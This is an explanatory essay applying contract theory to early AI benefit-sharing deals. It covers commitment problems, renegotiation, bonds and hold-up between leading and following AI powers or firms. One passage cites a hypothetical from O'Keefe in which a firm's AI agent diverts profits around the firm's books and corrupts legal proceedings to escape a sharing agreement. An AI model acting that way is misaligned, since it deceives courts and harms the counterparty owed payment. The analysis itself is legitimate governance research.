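# Renegotiation and early AI sharing deals: which terms survive once a leader emerges

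## The deal, the leader and three ways a term can fail

An early sharing deal is an agreement to divide the gains from advanced AI, reached before anyone knows who will lead in building it. The parties might be states, with the United States and China as the usual example, or the companies at the front of the field. The leader is the party that turns out to be ahead, and the follower is the one behind. The difficulty is that both sides sign while their prospects look alike, but the leader has to share its gains after their prospects have diverged.

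Proposals differ in what the parties would share. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China fix a division of all future resources. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe describes a deal between two firms close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most cognitive work. The firms agree to split the profits if both adopt the same minimum safety measures, so that neither has to race the other.

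### Why sign before anyone leads

The reasoning is the same as for insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not after. In Forethought's example, two powers have equal chances of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting control over all rivals. Without a deal, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. An even split would give each power 5,000 for certain.

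The gamble also pays about 5,000 on average, so a party that cared only about averages would have no reason to sign. Forethought instead assumes that each power has logarithmic utility, meaning that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that scale, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. An even chance of either has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The split gives each side fifty times as many units as that.

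This gain disappears as the leader becomes known. If the favourite's chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 10^(4*p*) units to the favourite and 10^(4(1−*p*)) to the other side, and neither will sign for less. The gain from dealing is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both amounts.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Gain from dealing |
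|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split until the favourite's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. Above that, they would both accept only a lopsided deal, and if the favourite is certain to win, they have nothing to trade.

Forethought argues that waiting to make a deal lowers the pair's expected gain at any odds, even when one power is already well ahead. Nobody can expect the odds to drift in a known direction, because a forecaster who expected that would already have changed the forecast. News can move the odds either way, but a move towards certainty reduces the gain by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it.

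Suppose one power has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and a coming test result is equally likely to move that to 65 or 95 per cent. If the powers sign now, and each takes its minimum plus half the gain, the favourite gets about 5,789 units and the other side 4,211. If they wait for the result and then divide by the same rule, the favourite gets either 5,186 or 8,154, a gamble it values as much as a certain 6,503. The other side gets 4,814 or 1,846, which it values at 2,981. The favourite therefore prefers to wait. But 6,503 and 2,981 add up to only 9,484 of the 10,000 units, so the weaker side can offer the favourite, say, 6,750 to sign today and keep 3,250, which leaves both better off than waiting. Anyone who wants power in many hands has a further reason to want an early deal, since deals struck near even odds leave power less concentrated.

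How well these results apply outside the model depends heavily on whether the payoffs are all-or-nothing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will bring neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against nuclear weapons. If the winner took 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, an even chance of either would be worth a certain 3,000. An even split of 5,000 each would still be better, but by much less than if the winner took everything. The leader would also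 gain less by breaking the deal, so doubt about a decisive advantage weakens both the case for a deal and the case against trusting one.

Shared uncertainty about who will lead offers little to most countries, because nobody expects them to win and, from their perspective, the leaders have already emerged. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, therefore look for sources of leverage, such as India's importance as a market for technology companies.

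Forethought worries most that people who sign early may not grasp what they are giving up, and may later think their reasoning was poor even by the standards of the day. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. Forethought suggests capping the fraction of future resources that anyone can commit, and letting a trusted arbiter void deals that were plainly ill-judged when the parties signed. But the leader will have the strongest incentive to claim that a deal was a mistake. Forethought still favours deals between major powers, which it considers the most promising kind and the hardest to bring about.

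### One hundred units

All of this assumes that the winner honors the deal. Forethought concedes that a party confident of taking most resources for itself would have a strong reason to defect, and that sanctions or damage to its reputation would hardly matter to it by then. An invented example shows what happens to the terms.

Suppose A and B have equal chances of leading and agree to split 100 units evenly. Then A takes the lead. If the deal now ended and no new one replaced it, A would get 90 units and B would get 5. These walk-away payoffs add up to 95, so 5 units would be lost, perhaps to duplicated work or a trade war. Those 5 units are the bargaining surplus, which is how much more the parties get in total by agreeing than by walking away.

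If both sides obey a court, A's lead doesn't change the deal. A can ask for more, but B can refuse and keep its 50.

Without a court, A can stop sharing and take its 90. This is a breach, because one party stops performing without the other's consent. A can do slightly better by threatening to leave and offering B new terms. If B accepts, this is a renegotiation, which means that both parties agree to replace the old terms, even if one was under pressure. If they split the surplus of 5 equally, each gets its walk-away payoff plus 2.5, so A gets 92.5 and B gets 7.5. A tougher or softer bargainer would change these figures a little, but B would still get between 5 and 10, and the original 50 would not affect the result.

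An early deal is worth less on the day it is signed if both sides expect to renegotiate it. If A and B have logarithmic utility, like Forethought's powers, an even chance of 90 or 5 units is worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed 21 units. A deal that holds is worth 50. A deal that both expect to end with 92.5 for the leader and 7.5 for the other is worth about 26. They could have reached the same terms without an early deal by waiting for the lead to emerge and bargaining then, so an early deal has value only to the extent that some of its terms survive.

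A starts with a commitment problem, meaning it cannot make its promise believed because it will later gain by breaking it. Even if A is sincere, B can foresee that A will face a choice between 50 and 90, so B doubts the promise. A doubts B's promise for the same reason. Political scientists use this idea to explain war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon argued that the lack of an authority above states does not by itself explain why they fight, and he described several kinds of commitment problem that might. Powell (2006) found that these problems share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, which can give the side about to fall behind a motive to attack first.

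A penalty for leaving would solve the problem if it cost A more than 40 units, the difference between 90 and 50. Patell and Guest explain that such a penalty may be hard to find because, if powerful AI brings enormous growth, a sum that looks ruinous at signing may look trivial to the leader who has to forfeit it. They also worry that intentions change along with power. The officials who made the promise may leave office, or may want different things once dominance is within reach, so even good evidence of A's present goodwill gives B little basis for predicting A's later intentions.

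### Breach, threat and mutual consent

A term of an early sharing deal can fail in three ways. The leader can breach it, the leader can use the threat of breach to win new terms, or both sides can come to prefer dropping it.

Outright breach is the crudest of these, and it can happen even where courts exist. In O'Keefe's example, one firm fears that the other will build an AI agent to maximise the value of its shares. The agent could earn money outside the firm and post cheques directly to the shareholders, so the profits due for sharing would never appear on the firm's books. It might also corrupt the legal proceedings. Being under the same law therefore doesn't guarantee two companies the outcome that A and B get with a court, because B receives its 50 only if a judge can find the money and order its payment.

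When agreement still saves something, a leader has reason to threaten to leave before it does so. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, explain when such a threat works, using a seller whose costs rise after the contract is signed and who demands a higher price. The threat is credible only if performing at the old price would cost the seller more than breach would, including expected damages. The buyer gives in only if the compensation she could expect is less than the original contract was worth to her. Some new price must also leave both of them better off than a breach would. With no court, A and B meet all three conditions. A gives up 40 units by staying in the deal and would owe no damages for leaving, B would get 5 units instead of 50 if A left, and a new agreement would save 5 units.

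Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that courts should uphold the new terms whenever the threat was credible, however coercive it looks. If courts cancelled those terms, the buyer still would not get the old price. A seller who knew that the concession would not stand would breach instead of bargaining, leaving the buyer worse off than under the new terms. Similarly, B would like 50 but must choose between 7.5 and 5.

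Choi and Triantis (2026) observe that parties to long-term commercial contracts often modify terms because bargaining power has shifted, with no new information about the project itself. They see a benefit in this flexibility, because a firm that expects its position to improve might refuse to sign rigid terms now but agree sooner if it can reopen them later. A state that expects to lead in AI might likewise sign a flexible deal and reject a firm one. But Choi and Triantis also warn that modification can undermine the allocation of risk. That is a serious drawback here, because A and B wanted the deal to protect them against the risk of losing.

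The remaining kind of failure involves no threat or victim, because all parties come to prefer dropping the term. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, illustrate it with a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the studying is over and everyone would rather cancel the test, but pupils who expect this may not study in the first place. New information can have the same effect as the passage of time. Parties often accept some waste in a contract to spread risk between them, but once they learn how the risk turned out, they no longer care about spreading it and want to eliminate the waste.

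Contract theorists call terms "renegotiation-proof" when they avoid this last failure, meaning that the parties would never jointly agree to replace them, whatever has happened since signing. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, applied the idea to a firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor. If the firm and workers both know all the facts, they will rewrite the contract to suit themselves once the competitor enters, so the contract doesn't deter entry. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that parties can gain by binding themselves against changes that both will later want, and proposed letting sophisticated parties write contracts that they cannot modify, which the law at the time did not allow.

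Most worries about AI deals concern a leader who breaches or threatens to, rather than two sides who both want to change the terms. The even split between A and B shows that a deal can withstand the second problem and not the first. With 100 units to divide, any change that gives A more gives B less, so A and B would never both choose a replacement while a court enforces the original. Theorists call such a split renegotiation-proof, but without a court it still leaves B with 7.5 units. Conversely, a penalty of more than 40 units would keep A from walking out, but it would not save a term that both sides wanted to drop, because neither would ask for the penalty.

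## Contract theory: which terms both sides would later agree to drop

Suppose a court now enforces every term of the deal between A and B as written, unless both agree to a change. Contract theorists often start from this assumption, which matches ordinary commercial law and rules out the danger that one side walks away. The remaining danger is that both sides will later want to drop a term.

An even split of 100 units is safe from renegotiation, because B would refuse any change in A's favour. A 70–30 split is just as safe, and so is a rule that gives 60 units to the leader, provided the court can tell who is leading.

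Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, proved a related result about sales. A buyer and a seller agree to trade an item at a later date, when both of them will know what it is worth to each side but a court will not. They would like the price to depend on those values. A contract can try to get them to reveal the values truthfully by having them make and challenge announcements in turn, and by threatening to cancel the sale if someone lies. But if the parties would always agree to go ahead with the sale anyway, the threat has no force, and the contract can only deliver a constant price. A and B could likewise rely on fixed shares, but they would struggle to enforce shares that depend on facts only the two of them know, such as the value of each side's unreleased models.

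Fixed shares do not reward or punish anyone's behaviour, so most deals need other terms as well. Suppose the deal requires safety inspections, and if either party refuses one, both must shut their data centres for a year and lose 15 units each. If A refuses an inspection, the shutdown would leave each party with 35 units instead of 50 and would not undo the refusal, so both would agree to waive it. A can foresee this, so the penalty gives it no reason to admit the inspectors. A fine of 15 units payable to B would work better, because B would not want to waive it.

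Dewatripont and Maskin point out that if the parties can foresee every situation and write a rule for it, the freedom to renegotiate can only hurt them, because they could have written any helpful change into the contract at the start.

### Threats and tests that lose their purpose

In Dewatripont's 1988 model, a firm tries to keep a competitor out of its market by promising its workers high severance pay. This makes layoffs so expensive that the firm would keep its output high even after a competitor arrived, which makes entry less attractive. But once the competitor had entered for good, the firm and its workers would agree to cancel the severance pay and cut output, so the contract does not deter entry. The contract has some deterrent effect if the firm or the workers have private information, because each side may then misstate its position to get better terms, and some of the excess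 output can remain after they renegotiate.

Two leading AI powers might promise each other to flood the market with cheap AI services whenever a third country built a rival system. Once that system existed, they could agree to drop the promise and save the money.

A term can also lose its purpose because the parties have learned something. Dewatripont (1989) studied this problem in labour contracts where only the firm knows how profitable it is. In a hypothetical AI deal, A and B insure each other against disappointing research, so a party whose models turn out weak receives 30 units from the other after two years. Only A knows how good its own models are, so it might make a false claim. The contract therefore requires a claimant to leave its computers idle for both years, which costs 5 units a year if its models are weak and 20 if they are strong. If A's models are weak, it claims and gains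 20 units overall. If they are strong, it would lose 40 units to collect 30, so it makes no claim.

After the first idle year, B believes that A is weak, and a second idle year would only waste 5 units. They agree to cancel it, and A accepts 27.5 units instead of 30. Both are better off, but the test no longer works. If A is strong, it can now idle for one year, lose 20 units, collect 27.5 and end up 7.5 ahead, so it will falsely claim to be weak.

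Dewatripont and Maskin describe several ways to limit this damage in a similar insurance model. For example, the contract can let some strong firms behave like weak ones at first, so that the insurer stays unsure and has less reason to relax the later test. The insurer therefore learns which firms are strong more slowly than it would if the parties could commit not to renegotiate.

Another option is to make the costly step hard to reverse. If A had to dismantle equipment that would take two years to replace, the step would already be done after the first year, and the parties could not agree to cancel it. The parties may also prefer not to monitor some early behaviour, because they cannot rewrite the contract in response to something they have not seen. In an AI deal, limiting monitoring would conflict with the inspections needed to catch cheating.

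Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied a long relationship between a seller and a buyer in which only the buyer knows how much he values the product. A buyer who turns down a high price reveals that he may value the product less, which tempts the seller to offer a discount. Buyers who expect the discount hold out for it. Hart and Tirole found that the best long-term contract, if the parties can renegotiate it, is closely related to the outcome when the seller of a durable good cannot commit to future prices. A leader that licensed its models to the follower at a high fixed price could face the same pressure to discount.

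*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) studies effort that an employer cannot observe. Suppose A and B hire a laboratory to do safety work. The laboratory has a 75 per cent chance of avoiding an accident that year if it makes an effort, and a 25 per cent chance if it does not. Its satisfaction from money is the square root of the amount, so it dislikes risk, and making the effort reduces its satisfaction by 2 units.

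A contract that pays the laboratory 36 after a safe year and 4 after an accident gives it just enough reason to make the effort. If the laboratory works, it expects a satisfaction of 5 from the money, or 3 after subtracting 2 for the effort. If it shirks, it also expects 3.

This contract costs A and B 28 on average. Once the laboratory has done the work, but before anyone knows how the year will turn out, the risk in its pay no longer serves a purpose. A flat payment of 26 would give the laboratory slightly more satisfaction than the risky pay and save A and B 2 units, so everyone prefers it. But if the laboratory expects the flat payment from the start, it has no reason to do the work.

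Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the employer therefore cannot get high effort with certainty. In equilibrium, the worker chooses at random between high and low effort, and the contract offers a choice between safe pay, meant for a worker who shirked, and risky pay, meant for one who worked hard. The employer's uncertainty about effort helps preserve the risky pay, because a flat payment high enough for a hard worker to accept would overpay a shirker.

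### Where the money goes after a breach

If A and B replace every wasteful outcome, the contract determines only what happens if their talks fail, and they bargain from there. Maskin and Moore (1999) built a general theory on this idea in *Implementation and Renegotiation*. They assume that the parties always move from the outcome in the contract to one that wastes nothing and leaves neither worse off. In one common version, the parties split the gain equally.

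A party may therefore choose a bad outcome on purpose. In one of Maskin and Moore's examples, a person chooses between a good option and one that is worse for everybody. He would normally pick the good one, but if he expects the others to replace the bad option with a third that he likes best, he will pick the bad one to start the negotiation. The same logic limits what a party can recover on money it has already invested. In their example of a sale, the limit is 50 cents for each dollar of benefit to the other side.

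This matters for the design of a bond, something of value that a party deposits and loses if it breaks the deal. Suppose again that no court enforces the split, so A can leave with 90 units while B gets 5, but A has now deposited 20 units with a bank that will follow its instructions. If the bank must pay the 20 units to B after a breach, A's payoff from walking away falls to 70 and B's rises to 25. A new agreement would still save 5 units, and if they split those equally, A gets 72.5 and B gets 27.5. B would have got 7.5 without the bond, so it gains the full 20.

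If the bank must destroy the deposit instead, A again has 70 units after a breach, but B has only 5. A new agreement would save 25 units, because it would also save the deposit. The two sides split this equally, so A gets 82.5 and B gets 17.5. B gains only 10 from the bond, because both sides want to avoid the waste and they share what they save.

| Bond | A's walk-away payoff | B's walk-away payoff | Units a new deal would save | A after a new deal | B after a new deal |
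|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5 | 5 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| 20, paid to B | 70 | 25 | 5 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| 20, destroyed | 70 | 5 | 25 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| 45, paid to B | 45 | 50 | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 45, destroyed | 45 | 5 | 50 | 70 | 30 |

A bond of 45 units payable to B would keep A in the deal, because A would get 50 by staying and at most 47.5 by leaving. If the bank had to destroy the 45 units instead, A could leave, bargain with B to save the deposit, and end up with 70. Destruction would deter A only if it happened automatically at the moment of breach, before A and B could agree to cancel it. Paying the injured party is therefore safer, but B would then profit from any finding that A had broken the deal, so someone impartial would have to decide whether A had.

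Sending the money to an outsider has much the same weakness as destroying it. Maskin and Tirole, in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, consider a contract that lets one party challenge the other's statements and makes the challenger pay a large fine to a third party if the challenge fails. Both parties would rather write a new contract than hand over the money. The challenged party would probably receive part of the fine under the new contract, so it might try to make even a justified challenge fail.

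An outsider who has a right to the money could in principle insist on being paid. But Dewatripont and Maskin warn that A and B can bribe the outsider to let them renegotiate, and that they gain by doing so whenever the original contract prescribes something wasteful. They suggest that a market might develop for third parties with a reputation for integrity. Maskin and Moore show that an honest outsider would be useful because payments to a third party can punish both sides at once, but they leave open whether a contract could prevent collusion.

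They also describe a punishment that needs no outsider. Suppose the contract says that after a dispute, a coin toss decides which party gets 95 units and which gets 5. Nothing is wasted, so any later change that helped the loser would hurt the winner, who would refuse it. Yet if both parties have logarithmic utility, as in Forethought's example, the gamble is worth only about 22 units to each, far less than a certain 50. The toss must follow the dispute immediately, because until the coin is tossed both would prefer to cancel it. Maskin and Moore disagreed with each other about whether this would be practical.

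Delay can also keep a threat from being renegotiated away. In a second model, Rubinstein and Wolinsky assumed that renegotiation takes time and that neither side can recover the value lost to the delay. The parties will then carry out a wasteful term if waiting to replace it would leave at least one of them no better off. Under this assumption, the price no longer has to be constant and can rise with the buyer's and the seller's valuations, as long as it stays between them. For A and B, a penalty that takes effect within hours would be more credible than one that leaves months for talks.

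### Clauses that forbid renegotiation

A clause that forbids any later change would be simpler, but courts generally refuse to enforce one. *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?* (Schmitz, 2005) quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in a 1919 case, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." On this view, parties who agreed to the clause can also agree to remove it.

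Maskin and Tirole see no obvious reason why rational parties could not bind themselves not to renegotiate, since irrevocable trusts already exist. A common reply is that courts hear about a contract only when somebody sues, so nobody will stop two parties who agree to drop it. Maskin and Tirole answer that the parties could register the contract publicly and carry it out before an arbitrator. They could also let either party collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract. Each would then have a motive to report any new agreement, so neither could safely sign one.

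The economist Oliver Hart pointed out to Maskin and Tirole that the parties might avoid such a rule by trading through a middleman. A ban on dealing with outsiders would prevent this but could block legitimate trade, so Maskin and Tirole would apply it only as a punishment after someone had departed from the contract. They accept that renegotiation is common and important in practice, and say economists still lack a theory of why rational parties allow it.

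Schmitz argues that it may be better for courts not to enforce such clauses, even if they could. In his model, an employer hires a worker with no savings for two periods. Suppose the worker minds effort as much as losing 1 unit of pay, success is worth 4.5 units to the employer, and effort raises the chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent. Effort is then worthwhile in both periods. But the worker cannot pay anything after a failure, so the employer has to offer him a bonus of 2.5 units for success to get him to make the effort.

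If the employer can rule out renegotiation, it does better to offer the second bonus only if the first period was a success. The worker wants the chance to earn that second bonus, so he will make an effort in the first period for a bonus of 2 instead of 2.5. This raises the employer's expected profit from 2.40 to 2.58. But after a failure the worker makes no effort in the second period, which reduces their combined gain from 3.40 to 3.08.

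If the parties can renegotiate, the employer will offer the second bonus even after a failure, because that raises its expected profit for that period from 0.9 to 1.2. The worker knows this, so the threat to withhold the bonus does not work, and the employer pays for effort in both periods from the start.

Schmitz's result depends on the worker's lack of money. If the worker could also make payments, the parties would choose the contract with the largest total gain and split that gain using cash payments. Rival states and large AI companies can usually make such payments, so the argument applies less strongly to them. Schmitz acknowledges that other versions of his model favour enforcing the clauses.

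In *Strategic renegotiation*, Huberman and Kahn (1988) support letting parties change their contracts with an example in which complex contracts are costly, so the parties sign one they expect to renegotiate, and society gains when they do. But as Schmitz observes, parties who benefit from such flexibility would have no reason to include a ban on renegotiation. The legal dispute concerns parties who want to be bound. Two states that wanted to be bound would face a more basic problem than the attitude of the courts, because governments that adopt a clause against amendments can also agree to repeal it.

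### A private coin toss

The working paper *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025) presents a way to discourage renegotiation without forbidding it. It starts from Fudenberg and Tirole's model and shows that the employer can achieve the same result as with full commitment, including high effort with certainty.

The safety laboratory example shows how the method works. The laboratory's contract still pays 36 after a safe year and 4 after an accident. But if A and B propose new terms, the laboratory may privately report the offer before answering it. The report triggers a coin toss whose result only the laboratory sees. After heads, the original contract pays 16 for a safe year and nothing after an accident. After tails, it pays 64 for a safe year and 16 after an accident. The laboratory then either accepts the new offer or keeps the original contract with the payments set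 by the toss.

Suppose A and B offer the flat payment of 26. After heads, the laboratory accepts, because the original contract has become much worse. After tails, it refuses, and A and B must pay 52 on average under the original contract. The offer therefore costs them 39 on average, compared with 28 without it.

A lower offer does not help A and B enough. The laboratory would accept as little as 9 after heads, but with the 52 it receives after tails, the average payment is still 30.5. To persuade the laboratory to accept after tails as well, A and B would have to offer at least 49. They therefore do best to leave the contract unchanged, and the laboratory still has a reason to work.

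If A and B make no offer, the laboratory gains nothing by pretending that they did, because the coin toss is worth the same to it on average as the original pay. The laboratory is also indifferent between working and shirking in this example. Attar and colleagues show that a small adjustment to the payments makes working strictly better for the laboratory and leaves the full-commitment result as the only equilibrium outcome.

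The method requires the report and the result of the toss to stay secret during the negotiation, because if A and B could see either one, they could write an offer that avoided the punishment. But a court must be able to check afterwards that they paid the right amount. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026), which replaces the earlier paper, solves this by keeping the communication private during the talks and publishing it only if the parties carry out the original contract. No trusted mediator has to read the messages or make the payments.

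They also provide code for a smart contract, a program that runs on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. The laboratory first records a scrambled version of its message and later reveals the original, and anyone can check that the two match. Since existing smart contracts cannot send a secret signal, this version tosses the coin in public. The laboratory secretly chooses between two kinds of report, one that wins on heads and one that wins on tails, so A and B still cannot tell whether it will accept their offer.

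The 2026 paper extends the result to an unlimited number of negotiating rounds. It also considers offers that add to the original contract without replacing it. A and B could promise the laboratory an extra payment that turned its risky pay into flat pay, but only if it had not triggered the coin toss. This would defeat the simple mechanism, so Attar and colleagues describe a modified one that resists such offers for a standard class of risk-averse preferences.

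All of these versions work only if the original contract stays in force until both sides accept a replacement. Attar and colleagues say that their construction does not in general carry over to settings where a party can withdraw on its own. Two companies under the same effective courts might meet this condition. Rival states generally would not, because a leader facing an expensive result could refuse to pay and leave the deal.

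A smart contract would not remove this problem. To pay the right amount, it needs a report of whether there was an accident, and in the 2026 paper the threat of punishment by a court keeps the person reporting honest. The contract also needs money to pay out, and in the earlier paper Attar and colleagues warn that the parties could empty the accounts it draws on. Locking up enough money for every possible payment would prevent this, but would usually be too expensive. For the laboratory, A and B would have to set aside 64 units for a contract that costs them 28 on average.

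Rival states could use cryptography to exchange sealed messages and toss a fair coin without trusting each other. Each would have to keep its messages secret from the other's intelligence service, which may be hard for the state with less capable AI. They would also need an inspector whose reports both accepted, and money that neither could withdraw.

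## Hold-up: what the follower loses by contributing first

An early sharing deal may require one party to contribute before the other pays. B might pause its own AI programme, hand over safety research, or refit a chip factory to suit A's designs. B cannot recover what it gave up, so A can then demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. It can happen even where courts work well, because contracts leave gaps and lawsuits take time. A party that expects hold-up may refuse to contribute.

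Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated the problem with the example of a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the rent to just above $3,500, and the printer will still do better to accept than to switch customers. Without the second publisher, the rent could fall to about $2,500 before the printer would do better to move the press elsewhere.

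The printer can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper cannot wait for a court to rule, so a threat to remove the press may work even if carrying it out would be illegal. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers generally do not, because they are in less of a hurry and can use presses anywhere in the country.

The economist Oliver Williamson had earlier described how parties can exploit each other once a deal leaves them with few alternative partners, and Victor Goldberg had written about a "hold up" problem in government regulation. Klein later added the "self-enforcing range". *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (Organizations and Markets, 2009) describes it as the set of outside changes that would not trigger hold-up, because the opportunist would lose its reputation and face retaliation. A change that took one party from level with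 its rival to far ahead could easily fall outside that range.

### Spending 10 to get back 8

Suppose B can make chips that are worth 50 units to A and cost B 30, so the trade creates a gain of 20. If B first spent 10 refitting its factory, the chips would cost only 14 to make, and the joint gain would rise by 16 to 36. But if A and B bargain over the price after the refit and split the gain equally, B's share rises only from 10 to 18. B would spend 10 to get back 8, so it doesn't refit the factory, even though the refit would leave the pair 6 better off overall.

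The 10 units do not affect the bargaining, because B has spent them whether or not the two sides agree. If B could make one final offer that A had to accept or refuse, B would collect the full 16, more than the 10 it spent on the refit. If A alone could make such an offer, B would get nothing back.

An investment is easier to protect if it is also useful elsewhere. Moore explains in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* that under an equal split, each party receives half of what its investment adds to the joint gain, plus half of what it adds to its own walk-away payoff. If the refit would also let B earn 6 units more from other customers, B would get back 11 units (8 plus 3) and would go ahead.

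### Who should own the factory

Williamson, and Klein and colleagues, had argued that one firm could avoid hold-up by buying the other. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, thought this argument didn't fully explain why a purchase would solve the problem. If A buys B's factory, the former owner becomes an employee who is as self-interested as before.

They answered that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out about its use. If a publisher's contract with a printer does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one. These "residual rights of control" determine what each party can do if talks fail, and therefore how much it can get from them.

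If B owns the chip factory, it can sell to other customers, and the refit returns 11 units. If A owns it, B loses that alternative and gets back only 8, so B should be the owner. But suppose A could also invest, by spending 10 units on software that would raise the joint gain by another 16. The software would be worth 6 units to A outside the deal, but only if A controlled the factory. If A owned the factory, A would invest and B would not. Grossman and Hart concluded that transferring control has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the party that loses control has less reason to invest.

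Hart and Moore (1990) extended the theory to show that assets which are useless apart should have the same owner, and that two parties should not both hold a veto over one asset. Giving one of them sole control would strengthen its incentive to invest without weakening the other's. But *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz 2001) describes an exception for research ventures, which Schmitz worked out with Stephanie Rosenkranz. A party that shares its know-how increases what its partner could earn by leaving, so it may share only if it can stop the partner from using the results alone. For this reason, two AI developers that pooled their research might want mutual vetoes over the resulting model.

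### Contracts that protect an investment

If a court could check the refit, the contract could require it. Most of the theory deals with a harder case, in which A and B can each see what the other has done but cannot prove it to a judge.

A contract that commits A to buy the chips for 40 units would solve the problem in this example. The refit would then raise B's profit from 10 to 26, so B would keep the full 16. But if A turned out not to need the chips, it would have to buy its way out of the contract, and B could demand more for releasing A if the chips were cheap to make. That possibility would give B a reason to spend too much on cutting costs. A smaller guaranteed order would reduce that incentive.

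Dewatripont, Rey and Aghion (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, proposed a contract for cases where both parties invest. It fixes a default level of trade, which applies if renegotiation fails, and gives one party all the bargaining power. If A has that power, it receives everything renegotiation adds, so it has full reason to invest in making the chips more valuable. B receives only its default payoff, so the parties choose a default order large enough to make B's investment worthwhile.

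For this to work, courts must be willing to order delivery of the default amount. The contract must also shift bargaining power, either by penalising delay or by making one party pay a deposit that is returned without interest. The depositor then loses money each day the talks continue, so it is keen to settle. Schmitz doubts that the parties can design their future bargaining in this way. A final offer has force only if refusing it would end the talks and waste the gains from trade. If the parties could commit to that, they could also commit to the wasteful penalties that renegotiation is supposed to rule out.

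Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, took the bargaining procedure as given. Their contract lets the seller choose whether to deliver and makes the payment depend on that choice. If A pays 40 units on delivery and nothing otherwise, B will deliver with or without the refit and keep the whole saving of 16. Because the price is fixed, A also keeps the whole return on its own investments. The court only needs to be able to tell whether B delivered. Schmitz points out that the result also depends on the bargaining procedure, which gives A the entire gain from any renegotiation.

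Such contracts can still work when one side has private information. In an example from *Contract Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation* (Evans and Reiche, 2014), a buyer can invest 0.5 units to make a product more useful to him, but he would get back only about 0.42 if the seller set her terms afterwards. A more generous contract signed in advance makes the investment worthwhile. Once the buyer has invested, the seller would like to be less generous, but buyers sometimes understate how much they value the product, which leaves her just unsure enough that her best new offer is the original contract. The method fails if the quantities in the contract rise too steeply with the buyer's valuation.

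### When a contract adds nothing

The fixed price protects B because the refit lowers B's own costs. Suppose B could instead spend 10 units on making better chips, which would be worth 66 to A and still cost 30 to make. At a fixed price of 40, B earns 10 before the cost of the improvement, whether or not it makes it. With no contract, B would get 8 of the extra 16 in value, which is still less than the 10 it spent.

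Che and Hausch (1999) showed that this weakness goes beyond fixed prices. Even a very elaborate contract may do no better than no contract when an investment mainly benefits the other side and the parties will renegotiate any wasteful outcome and split the gain. Tirole illustrates the difficulty in *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with an example in which A promises to pay a research laboratory 12 units for a discovery worth 16. When the discovery arrives, A can pretend that it is useless, refuse it, and then bargain the price down to 8, and a court cannot tell this from an honest refusal.

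Hold-up is a serious problem for early sharing deals because safety research, data and know-how mainly help whoever receives them. Schmitz notes that a contract can still protect investments in them if renegotiation gives all of the gain to one party, provided that only one side invests or that they invest in turn.

Ilya Segal found a different limit in 1999, which also applies to investments that help the investor. In his model, the parties can describe many possible goods when they sign, but they don't know which one they will want to trade. Some of the others will be worthless to the buyer, and the rest needlessly expensive to make. Suppose A promises B access to an AI system in five years. If the contract lets A choose the system, A can threaten to supply a useless one, and if it lets B choose, B can threaten to demand one that is very expensive to run. Segal showed that as the number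 of possible goods grows, the best contract barely improves on having none, unless the parties can rule out renegotiation.

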